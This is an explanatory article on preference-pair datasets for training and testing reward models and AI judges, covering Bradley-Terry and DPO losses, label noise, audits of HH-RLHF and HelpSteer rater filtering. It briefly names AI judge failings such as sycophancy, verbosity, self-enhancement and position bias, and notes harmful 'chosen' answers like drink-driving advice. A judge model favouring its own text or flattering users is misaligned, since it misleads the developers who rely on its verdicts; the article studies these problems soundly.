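# Preference pairs for training and testing AI judges: which labels can be trusted, and what wrong labels do

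## What a preference pair is and how its label can be wrong

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that marks one of them as better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or well-judged answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a model towards the answers people prefer. Comparing answers takes people time and money, so language models now do much of it too. A model that reads one or more answers and gives its verdict in text is called an AI judge. Developers use preference pairs both to train AI judges and to test them, and both uses depend on labels that are sometimes wrong.

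### One pair and its two uses

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows a pair whose prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first. Practitioners call the picked answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and a dataset stores the pair as a triplet $(x, y_c, y_r)$ of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer.

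Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong. Annotators also tend to give more information than the final label keeps. Some grade each answer from 1 to 5, and the developer derives a pair from the grades. Others rate how strongly they prefer one answer to the other; Anthropic's early data collection used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that in practice almost everyone then reduces the scale to chosen and rejected for training, so slight and strong preferences get the same label.

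As a training example, the pair shows a model which answer to favour. That model may be an AI judge or a reward model, which gives each answer a score. It may also be the policy, the language model that developers train with a judge's verdicts or a reward model's scores. To test a judge or reward model with such pairs, the tester hides the labels, asks the judge which answer in each pair is better (or compares the reward model's two scores), and counts how often the result matches the label. Guessing gets half the pairs right. If a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error.

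### From a label to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The annotator never supplied a number, only a choice, and the Bradley-Terry model bridges the gap. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way to turn the results of paired comparisons, such as matches between sports teams, into a strength for each competitor. For two answers with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

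$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding 100 to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

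Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the Rayleigh answer is σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the same scores would give the recorded label a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard one training step pushes the two scores, is one minus the probability of the recorded label, so it is 0.18 with the right label and 0.82 with the wrong one. A wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks well, like this one, therefore pushes the scores more than four times as hard as the right label would, and in the wrong direction.

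*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the formula assumes about annotators. It assumes that each answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values and picks the answer with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, centred on zero. The paper also notes that preference data is very unlike the results of a sports league, because teams meet many times, while a dataset typically compares any given answer with another only once. There is therefore usually no repeat comparison to contradict a wrong label, and the reward model can discount the label only by using what it has learned from similar answers.

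*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy can be trained without a separate reward model, because the score can be computed from the policy itself. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the score of an answer is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry loss. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the current scores disagree with the label. Flipped labels on easy pairs therefore get a large weight here too.

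### Judges that write out their reasons

An AI judge returns text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and names a winner or a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a mark. In reference-guided grading, it also gets a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. The paper's pairwise prompt asks for an explanation and then a single letter (A, B, or C for a tie). A developer can use an existing language model as a judge without further training, or train it for the job. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes a method that trains a language-model evaluator on users' choices so that it can be used in place of a reward model. A person can read and dispute a judge's reasons, which isn't possible with a bare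 score such as 2.0, but the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each answer on its own, so the order of the two answers cannot matter. A pairwise judge reads one answer after the other and can show position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it is placed. A judge with a strong bias towards the first place picks whichever of the Rayleigh answer and the vague answer comes first. If a test always put the chosen answer first, a judge that replied "A" to everything would score 100 percent. Zheng and colleagues propose asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and declaring a win only when the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. Shuffling the order at random needs only one judgement per pair and evens out the bias over many pairs, but any single verdict may still depend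 more on the order than on the answers.

### Slips and close calls

Label noise means wrong or arbitrary labels, whatever their cause, and the flip rate is the share of pairs whose label points to the worse answer. Measuring the flip rate requires a more reliable source than the label for which answer is worse. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a preference noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, such as the choices of domain experts. Any measured flip rate is therefore a rate of disagreement with a chosen reference, and errors in that reference can make the measured rate wrong.

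The simplest failure is a slip, such as when a tired annotator misreads an answer or hits the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) also lists unclear guidelines and administrators' mistakes, and treats all of these as fixable once someone finds them. Slips are close to random noise, which affects pairs regardless of their content. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) defines random noise as replacing the true label with an arbitrary draw from the whole rating scale. This noise rate differs from a flip rate because the draw can match the true label. With only two labels, it matches half the time, so replacing a fifth of the labels this way flips only a tenth of them.

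Other mistakes happen because the comparison is hard. Few attentive readers would prefer the vague answer about the sky, but two decent explanations of Rayleigh scattering might divide a panel evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term instance-dependent noise for any noise whose error probability varies from item to item.

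Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give the two standard noise models for these failures. In the first, every label flips with the same probability ε. In the second, the label depends on the reward margin, the difference between the true scores $r^*$ of the better answer $y_w$ and the worse answer $y_l$. The label comes out right with probability

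$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\omega}\right),$$

and a larger ω brings it nearer to a guess. The table works out the chance of a wrong label for a few margins.

| Reward margin | Fixed flips, ε = 0.2 | Uncertainty, ω = 1 | Uncertainty, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 38% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 18% | 32% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 5% | 18% |

With ω = 1, the second model is the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model based on that formula already allows for raters disagreeing about close calls, and given enough labels, a larger ω moves the scores closer together without changing their order. Flips at a fixed rate fit the formula less well because they affect lopsided pairs as often as close ones, but they preserve the majority as long as the rate is below one half. For example, if 82 percent of raters would choose the better answer and a fifth of all labels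 are then flipped at random, 69 percent of the labels still favor that answer.

Gao and colleagues use both models and add a third for labels that come from an imperfect reward model. It adds a random error, drawn from a normal distribution, to each answer's true score and prefers the answer with the higher total. This model also flips pairs with close true scores more often than pairs with a large gap. Real labellers favour certain kinds of answer, and the model's random errors still don't reflect that.

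### Biases that labellers share

Systematic noise consists of wrong labels with a common cause. Lambert lists several biases in preference data: favouring responses that are long, use certain formatting, agree with the user's stated beliefs (sycophancy), or open well regardless of what follows. AI judges that supply labels also have biases. Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as favouring a longer answer even when it is no clearer or more accurate, and self-enhancement bias as favouring text the judge wrote.

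Collecting more labels for a pair reduces random error but does not correct a bias that the raters share. For example, if a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, 62 percent of unbiased raters choose it. A majority vote of three independent raters is then right 68 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right more than 99 percent of the time. If every rater adds one point for length, the long answer leads by 0.5 and only 38 percent of raters choose the better answer. A majority vote of three is then right 32 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101, which looks more convincing, is right less than 1 percent of the time.

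*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters' condition. In its model, the score a rater gives an answer depends on the rater's state at the time, such as prolonged stress, and the reward model fits an average over states. If the states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects fade as labels accumulate. If the same working conditions push many raters in one direction, the bias remains. The paper offers this as a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data. But the reasoning applies to any shared cause, and a shared bias conflicts with the assumption that biases centre on zero. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, uses the distinction between systematic and random variation to decide whether a model can learn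 from the variation. For example, a reward model can learn quite well that raters prefer longer answers, and it then treats length as quality.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses "systematic" more narrowly, to describe annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference by one step, up or down with equal chance. These errors have no common direction, and they affect two-way labels mainly for pairs near the middle of the scale.

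### Pairs with no right label

All of this assumes that one answer really is better, but for an ambiguous pair no label is the only defensible one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from datasets in which several raters judged each pair. In one example, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another, the prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer introduces itself as a database server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. The paper sorts the causes of disagreement between raters into four classes: an underspecified task, the style of the answer, differences over refusals, and errors in the answers. Only the last has much to do with correctness, and even there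 raters may notice the same error and weigh it differently.

Better instructions remove some ambiguity. A guideline that asks for the shortest adequate answer settles the necklace pair, and Xu and Jurgens observe that the same text can be clear under one formulation of the task and ambiguous under another. Other pairs remain ambiguous under any guideline. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests reward models with the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which can be answered with "red" or "green". A flip rate is meaningless for such pairs, yet an audit that counts every disagreement will record many of them as errors. The Bradley-Terry formula can't distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one that divides raters into two firm camps, because both have a predicted probability of one half.

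### Grounds for trusting a label

A pair is trusted if its label comes with a stated reason to believe it. The weakest reason is that a person read both answers and chose one. In matters of taste there may be no better source for the label, but one person's choice can be wrong in any of the ways described above.

Agreement among several raters protects better against slips. Three independent raters who each err a fifth of the time produce a wrong majority in about one pair in ten. Statisticians have gone beyond simple voting since 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated the true labels and each rater's error rates together, as Xu and Jurgens recount. These methods assume that every item has one true label, so they treat genuine disagreement over an ambiguous pair as rater error.

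A language model can also rate the answers, and the dataset's builder then pairs a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one. This is cheap enough for very large datasets. But a single model supplies all the labels, so its errors are likely to share causes.

In some tasks, a correctness check can replace opinion as the source of the label. For a calculation, a program compares each answer's final result with the known solution, and the correct answer becomes the chosen one. The check tests only the final result, so the chosen answer may still be the worse explanation.

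The last ground for a label is construction, in which the builder deliberately makes one answer worse and labels it as the rejected one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only. The builder asks a model once with the lowercase instruction and once without it, stores both answers under the full prompt, and marks the first as chosen. A few lines of code can confirm that only the first answer follows the instruction. Malik and colleagues obtained some of their wrong answers by instructing a model to make subtle factual errors. This method can fail if the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly. The pair then holds two good answers, and the label shows only which one the builder meant to make worse.

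## HH-RLHF: pairs labelled by one crowdworker each

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a dataset of about 170,000 preference pairs that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected from crowdworkers and described in 2022. Each label records one person's choice, which is the weakest basis for trusting a label. Developers still used the dataset widely, and Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 200 models trained on it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Researchers who study label noise have made several independent estimates of how often its labels are wrong, and these estimates differ a lot.

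### How Anthropic collected the pairs

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Each worker typed messages in a chat window and picked one of two model-written replies at each turn. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. A conversation typically gave about four pairs, all labelled by the worker who had written the prompts. Most replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. The two replies in a pair could come from the same model or different ones, and the models changed as Anthropic trained new versions on the incoming data.

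In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more harmful* one, so the "chosen" answer in the dataset's red-teaming pairs is the one the worker didn't pick. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking. The instructions warned workers not to reward false statements, but workers still often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

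Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which must have removed some ambiguous pairs.

The researchers did not screen workers by the quality of their labels. Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the data, and the researchers judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming that good writers would also be good at choosing between replies. They also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but this penalised workers who raised difficult topics, because reviewers agreed less about the replies on those topics.

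Afterwards the researchers compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 test pairs and found that they agreed on about 63 percent, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Guessing would give 50 percent. If the researchers were always right, 37 percent of the workers' labels on these pairs would be wrong. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. The researchers suspected that the sample was harder than the rest of the data, since their reward model also did several points worse on it. The reward model, which was trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if some of the workers' errors are random and average out over many pairs.

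With only one label per pair, researchers can't tell a slip from the choice of a rater who has no stable opinion, as they can with HelpSteer's repeated ratings. Many pairs also contained two answers of similar quality. *SEAL* (2024) classified the answers in all 160,800 training pairs and counted 78 percent of the chosen answers as helpful, against 70 percent of the rejected ones. It counted 94 percent of the chosen answers and 90 percent of the rejected ones as harmless.

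Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the chosen answers in the harmlessness part. Only 11.8 percent were refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and crowdworkers chose them because the alternative was worse. These labels may all be correct as comparisons, but a developer who fine-tunes a model to imitate the chosen answers, as many do before DPO, is training it on a lot of harmful text.

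### Ten reward models as a check on the labels

An early large audit of the labels came from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different random order each time, and computed the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_c) - r_m(x,y_r)\big).$$

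A large positive gap means that the ten models, on average, scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one. For example, the gap is 9.16 for a pair where the user asks for a singer's home address, the chosen answer refuses, and the rejected answer supplies an address. The gap is only 0.0027 for a pair where the user wants help with a running routine and both answers ask what kind. The gap was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, which means the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they had trained on those labels.

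To test whether the gap reflects correctness, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, label their validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4 percent of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 would therefore probably reverse a label with a strongly negative gap, but a gap just below zero is little help in predicting whether it would. The 25 percent includes both wrong labels and ambiguous pairs, so it isn't the share of labels that are wrong.

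The researchers next divided the training pairs into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation pairs. The models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the other six tenths produced useful models. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, those pairs became useful training data too.

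They also tried softening the labels, a technique called label smoothing. Writing Δ for the score gap of a single reward model, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which treats the recorded label as right with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, at a gap of about 2.2, and pushing the scores further apart makes it worse. The ordinary loss keeps rewarding a wider gap however wide it already is. Softening reduced the damage from the lowest tenth, as flipping did.

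On the full dataset, which reward model did better depended on who had labelled the validation pairs. Against the crowdworkers' labels, the model trained on the untouched data did better than the ones trained on flipped or softened labels. Against GPT-4's labels, its accuracy fluctuated a lot during training, while the others were stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model trained on the untouched data was fitting the noise. The crowdworkers' validation labels contain the same kinds of error as their training labels, so a model that has learned those errors scores higher on them. A developer who relied on those validation labels would have kept the model trained on the untouched data.

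The effect carried over to policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy moved away quickly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but at a steady pace when the labels were flipped or softened. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the improvements were clear on harmful prompts and smaller on helpful prompts.

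The ten reward models' errors aren't independent, though, because all ten were trained on the same labels. If most crowdworkers favour longer answers, a pair correctly labelled in favour of the shorter answer gets a negative gap from all ten, and GPT-4 may have the same bias.

Pan and colleagues used another method, Cleanlab, which looks for labels to which a classifier assigns a low probability. It flagged 39 percent of HH-RLHF. They counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the tool assessed each answer separately. That suits this dataset badly, since a harmful answer labelled "chosen" because the alternative was worse will look mislabelled on its own. By the hand count above, the dataset contains thousands of such answers.

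### Comparing each label with its neighbours

In the most detailed audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues searched for labels that clash with the labels on similar prompts. In one pair they found, a user who has had a few drinks says they feel fine and asks whether it is all right to drive. The crowdworker preferred the answer that suggests a practice drive to find out over the one that advises against driving drunk and suggests taking a bus or an Uber.

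The audit first converts every prompt into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. It then links each pair to the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. The drink-driving pair's neighbours include one where a user wants help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge and a refusal is labelled the better response.

Next, a language model (Qwen3.5-9B) reads a conversation with its two answers in random order, and the auditors note how probable it finds the crowdworker's choice. They repeat this with one neighbour placed in front as a worked example, label included. Let $x_i$ be the conversation with its two answers, $y_i$ the recorded choice, and $(x_j, y_j)$ the neighbour. The neighbour's influence is

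$$\Delta_{i,j} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The influence is negative if seeing a refusal to help with the drink-driving charge makes the "practice drive" label less probable. The auditors average the influence of the 15 neighbours, then measure how many standard deviations this average is from the averages of the surrounding pairs.

The "Shapley" in the title refers to the Shapley value from game theory, which is a group member's average contribution over all possible subgroups. Each pair has 15 neighbours and so 32,768 subgroups. Song and colleagues instead look at neighbours one at a time, which takes 16 readings per pair and less than ten hours of GPU time for all 160,800 pairs. In a trial on 200 records from another dataset, this shortcut's ranking of neighbours correlated with a fuller estimate at 0.66 on average. Two halves of the fuller estimate correlated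 with each other at only 0.73, so the shortcut loses little.

Strongly negative and strongly positive scores are both suspicious. At the negative end, the label looks ordinary until the model is given the neighbours, which cut the label's probability to less than a quarter of what it was. Filters that look at each pair in isolation miss almost all errors of this type, and one such filter missed 965 of 968. At the positive end, the model gives the crowdworker's choice such a low probability without neighbours that nearly any example raises it.

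The auditors flagged the 8,500 pairs furthest from the middle, 5.3 percent of the training set. They matched each with the neighbour that lowered its label's probability the most and gave both to an arbitrator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They instructed it to report a contradiction only if at least one label was objectively wrong, and not to report toss-ups. It found a contradiction in 41 percent of the matches, which gave 3,873 flawed pairs. About 1,100 of these came from outside the 8,500 and had entered the audit as neighbours. Some of the wrong labels favour dangerous advice over a refusal, and others favour made-up facts, pointless clarifying questions or answers that break off mid-sentence.

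An arbitrator that finds fault too readily could produce any number of "errors", so the comparison with a random sample matters more than the count. The arbitrator found the flagged pair itself at fault in 32.4 percent of cases, compared with 14.9 percent of 1,490 random pairs that the auditors treated in the same way. Flagging therefore roughly doubles the chance of finding a bad label. The random sample also gives the closest thing to a flip rate for the whole dataset, at least by Gemini's standard. It implies about 24,000 flawed training pairs, about six times as many as the audit confirmed.

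### What the flawed pairs do during DPO

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the full, uncorrected training set and tracked different groups of pairs. Their main measure was reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher DPO score than the rejected one. After 1,200 training steps, reward accuracy was 71 percent on a clean sample and 41 percent on the confirmed flawed pairs. Although the model had seen both groups in training, it scored the rejected answer higher in most of the flawed pairs.

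The losses show when this happens. At step 100, the average losses of all groups were within 0.03 of one another. By step 1,200, the average loss had fallen to 0.54 on the clean pairs and risen to 0.96 on the flawed ones, well above the 0.69 that a model gets by giving both answers the same score. At these average losses, DPO weights a flawed pair about one and a half times as heavily as a clean one, and the flawed pair pushes the model in the wrong direction. The other pairs still outweigh the flawed ones because there are more of them.

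Training conflicted with the recorded labels of many of the flawed pairs even before the losses separated. For each pair, the researchers worked out which change to the model's parameters would increase the loss on that pair, and compared it with the change that training made between steps 100 and 600. Training moved against the recorded label for 56.7 percent of the flawed pairs, 37.0 percent of the clean pairs, and 44.9 percent of the pairs that the audit had flagged but the arbitrator had cleared. The cleared pairs had almost the same loss as the flawed pairs at step 100, so the arbitrator's verdict reflected more than difficulty.

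This is good evidence that the flawed labels conflict with what the rest of the dataset teaches. DPO scores are measured against a frozen copy of the model, so the 41 percent isn't just a preference the model had before training. But this doesn't establish that the labels are wrong. If most crowdworkers shared a bias, the few correct labels that went against it would also conflict with the rest of the dataset.

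### Errors in the test split, and arbitrators who disagree

HH-RLHF also has 8,552 test pairs. Song and colleagues flagged 450 of them, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. The error rate was 31.5 percent among flagged pairs and 18.4 percent among randomly chosen ones.

No person rechecked these labels, but the auditors sent the flagged test pairs and their neighbours to two more arbitrators, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three arbitrators agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the cases, and all three agreed on only 48 percent. At least two confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

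Differences in strictness explain rather little of the disagreement, although Song and colleagues consider them the main cause. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4 percent of cases, Llama in 35.0 percent and Claude in 25.2 percent. If strictness were the only difference, the other two would have found a contradiction in every case where Claude did, and all three would have agreed on about 87 percent of cases. Random verdicts at the same rates would have produced 33 percent agreement. The actual figure was 48 percent, much closer to random, so the arbitrators mostly disagree about which labels are wrong rather than how many.

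Gemini's verdicts are fairly stable. It repeated its earlier verdict in 90 of 99 training cases, and on random pairs it showed no clear tendency to blame whichever came first. However, it may not be applying the same standard as the crowdworkers. The arbitration prompt gives "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline, whereas workers in the helpfulness task were asked to choose the more helpful reply. Some of the labels counted as errors could therefore be correct for the task the workers were given.

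As support, the auditors had three other models judge which answer was better. The models disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 37 percent of all test pairs, on 73 to 83 percent of the errors that Gemini confirmed, and on 87 to 95 percent of those that all three arbitrators confirmed. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the audit selects labels that a language model finds improbable. Even on flagged pairs that Gemini cleared, the models disagreed with the label 53 to 61 percent of the time. Comparing confirmed errors with these cleared pairs is fairer, and still leaves a difference of around 20 to 30 points, which could reflect preferences that language models share.

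The 38 unanimous cases are quite convincing, but the total of 3,873 is less certain because it depends on Gemini alone. The twofold difference between flagged and random training pairs is more reliable than the total, since the same arbitrator judged both groups by the same standard.

### Retraining on repaired labels

To test whether removing or correcting the flawed pairs helps, Song and colleagues trained the same model from scratch on four versions of the training set. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, scored against the reversed labels.

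| Training set | Change | Pairs left | All test pairs | 142 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | None | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Sanitized | Delete confirmed errors | 156,660 | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Metric-only | Delete flagged pairs without arbitration | 152,146 | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Repaired | Flip 2,890 labels, delete 974 pairs | 159,516 | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The best overall result was 68.96 percent against 68.45, or 44 more correct test pairs out of 8,535. This small gain is uncertain, because another run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55 percent. The researchers also continued training from a shared checkpoint, with five random seeds on the repaired data and five on the uncleaned data. On the 142 reversed pairs, every run on the repaired data scored higher than every run on the uncleaned data, by 3.6 points on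 average. On the whole test set with Gemini's corrections, the average difference was 0.15 points.

The improvement on the reversed pairs is therefore real, but Gemini both set those test labels and decided which training labels to flip, so a model that agrees more with Gemini will do better on them whether or not Gemini's judgments are right. The metric-only version is useful here because its training data was prepared without an arbitrator, and it did as well as any other version. However, it lost about 5,000 pairs that Gemini judged sound. PrefCleanBench later compares removing, flipping and discounting suspect pairs on this dataset.

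There are two reasons to expect a small overall gain. The repair changed only 2.4 percent of the training pairs and, if the random sample is representative, left about five-sixths of the flawed ones in place. Some of the test labels are also wrong. If 18 percent are wrong, a model that always picked the better answer would score only about 82 percent.

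## HelpSteer: several raters per pair, and what their disagreement means

Each HH-RLHF pair has only one label, so we can't tell whether a second rater would have made the same choice. NVIDIA has three to five people judge each pair in its HelpSteer preference datasets, and their ratings often conflict. How a developer should handle a contested pair depends on why the raters disagree. Someone may have made a mistake, the raters may have different tastes, or some may have had no preference.

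### From raw ratings to a label

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) hired raters through the contractor Scale AI. A rater first grades each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. The rater then compares the two answers on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), and writes down the reason. The researchers left zero off the scale so that raters would look harder for differences instead of calling a tie, though a rater can declare both answers invalid. Under the guidelines, following the prompt's instructions matters most, then correctness, formatting and clarity. "Slightly better" covers minor differences and personal preference, and a rater who finds two answers equally good should pick the shorter one.

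Suppose five raters score a pair −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The researchers keep the three ratings closest to one another, here −2, −2 and −1, and round their average of −1.67 to −2. The final label marks Response 1 as better, with a strength of 2. It doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred Response 2, one of them strongly.

The researchers discard any pair whose closest three ratings span more than two points, which removed 10 percent of the pairs. Ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, are discarded because the closest three span four points. The researchers also exclude from training any pair whose average rating rounds to zero, which removed another 22 percent and left 7,118 pairs. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so that pair is excluded even though a majority vote would have given it a label.

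The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after they kept the closest three ratings and removed the widely spread pairs, and 0.878 without the zeros. The increase is weak evidence about the raters, because the filter selects for agreement. If three raters chose among the six options by rolling a die, the filter would keep 28 percent of the pairs, and kappa on those would be about 0.8. The raw 0.489 is more informative, as is the filter's failure rate, which was only 10 percent for real pairs compared with 72 percent for random ratings.

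*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 40,476 pairs. The answers came from 17 models, and more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged them. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of the 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. Raters could search the web but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. After the same kind of filtering, kappa was 0.890.

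High agreement doesn't rule out shared habits among the raters. Scale AI's raters judged the general, science and coding pairs, and most of their preferences were near 2 or −2. In the multilingual pairs, which came from another contractor, preferences clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may train their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

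The reward models trained on the English and multilingual pairs also differed in how much they favoured length. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that holds the same answers in concise and wordy versions, both models picked the right answer about 85 percent of the time when both answers were concise. When the wrong answer was the wordy version, the English-trained model fell to 60 percent and the multilingual one to 78 percent, even though the English raters had the higher kappa. The longer answers in the English training pairs may have been better, so the larger drop doesn't show that the English labels are wrong.

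### Disagreement as error

Outvoting or filtering out dissenting raters is easiest to justify when the guidelines make clear which response is better. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the prompt is for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters. One response follows the format, while the other uses capitals and recommends exercise on the grounds that it increases respiration. A rater who prefers the second response has overlooked something, so discarding that preference loses no useful information.

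Wang and colleagues also have experimental support. Their best reward model before a final adjustment scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 labelled pairs. When they put the pairs with widely spread ratings back into the training data, the score fell to 92.7, and when they also used all the ratings instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. One would expect these drops if the extra ratings were mostly noise.

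These differences are small, and for every version the researchers reported the best RewardBench score among several saved checkpoints. RewardBench also consists largely of pairs with a clear winner, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. A reward model that ignores differences in taste loses little accuracy on such a test. The result therefore supports filtering when training a reward model for this kind of test, but it doesn't show that the raters who were filtered out were wrong.

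The written reasons fit the view that raters mostly judge substance. A language model classified 61 percent of them as discussing correctness and 24 percent as discussing length. The reasons were less useful for training. A model trained to write the justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained only on the choice.

### Disagreement as taste

Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on HelpSteer2-Preference, went back to the ratings that NVIDIA had filtered out. They analysed 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, using the helpfulness grades, and 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if the raters disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24 percent of the pairs diverged, and in MultiPref, 39 percent did. The researchers then read samples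 of these pairs and noted the likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Formatting | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |
| Underspecified prompt | 22% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% | 14% |
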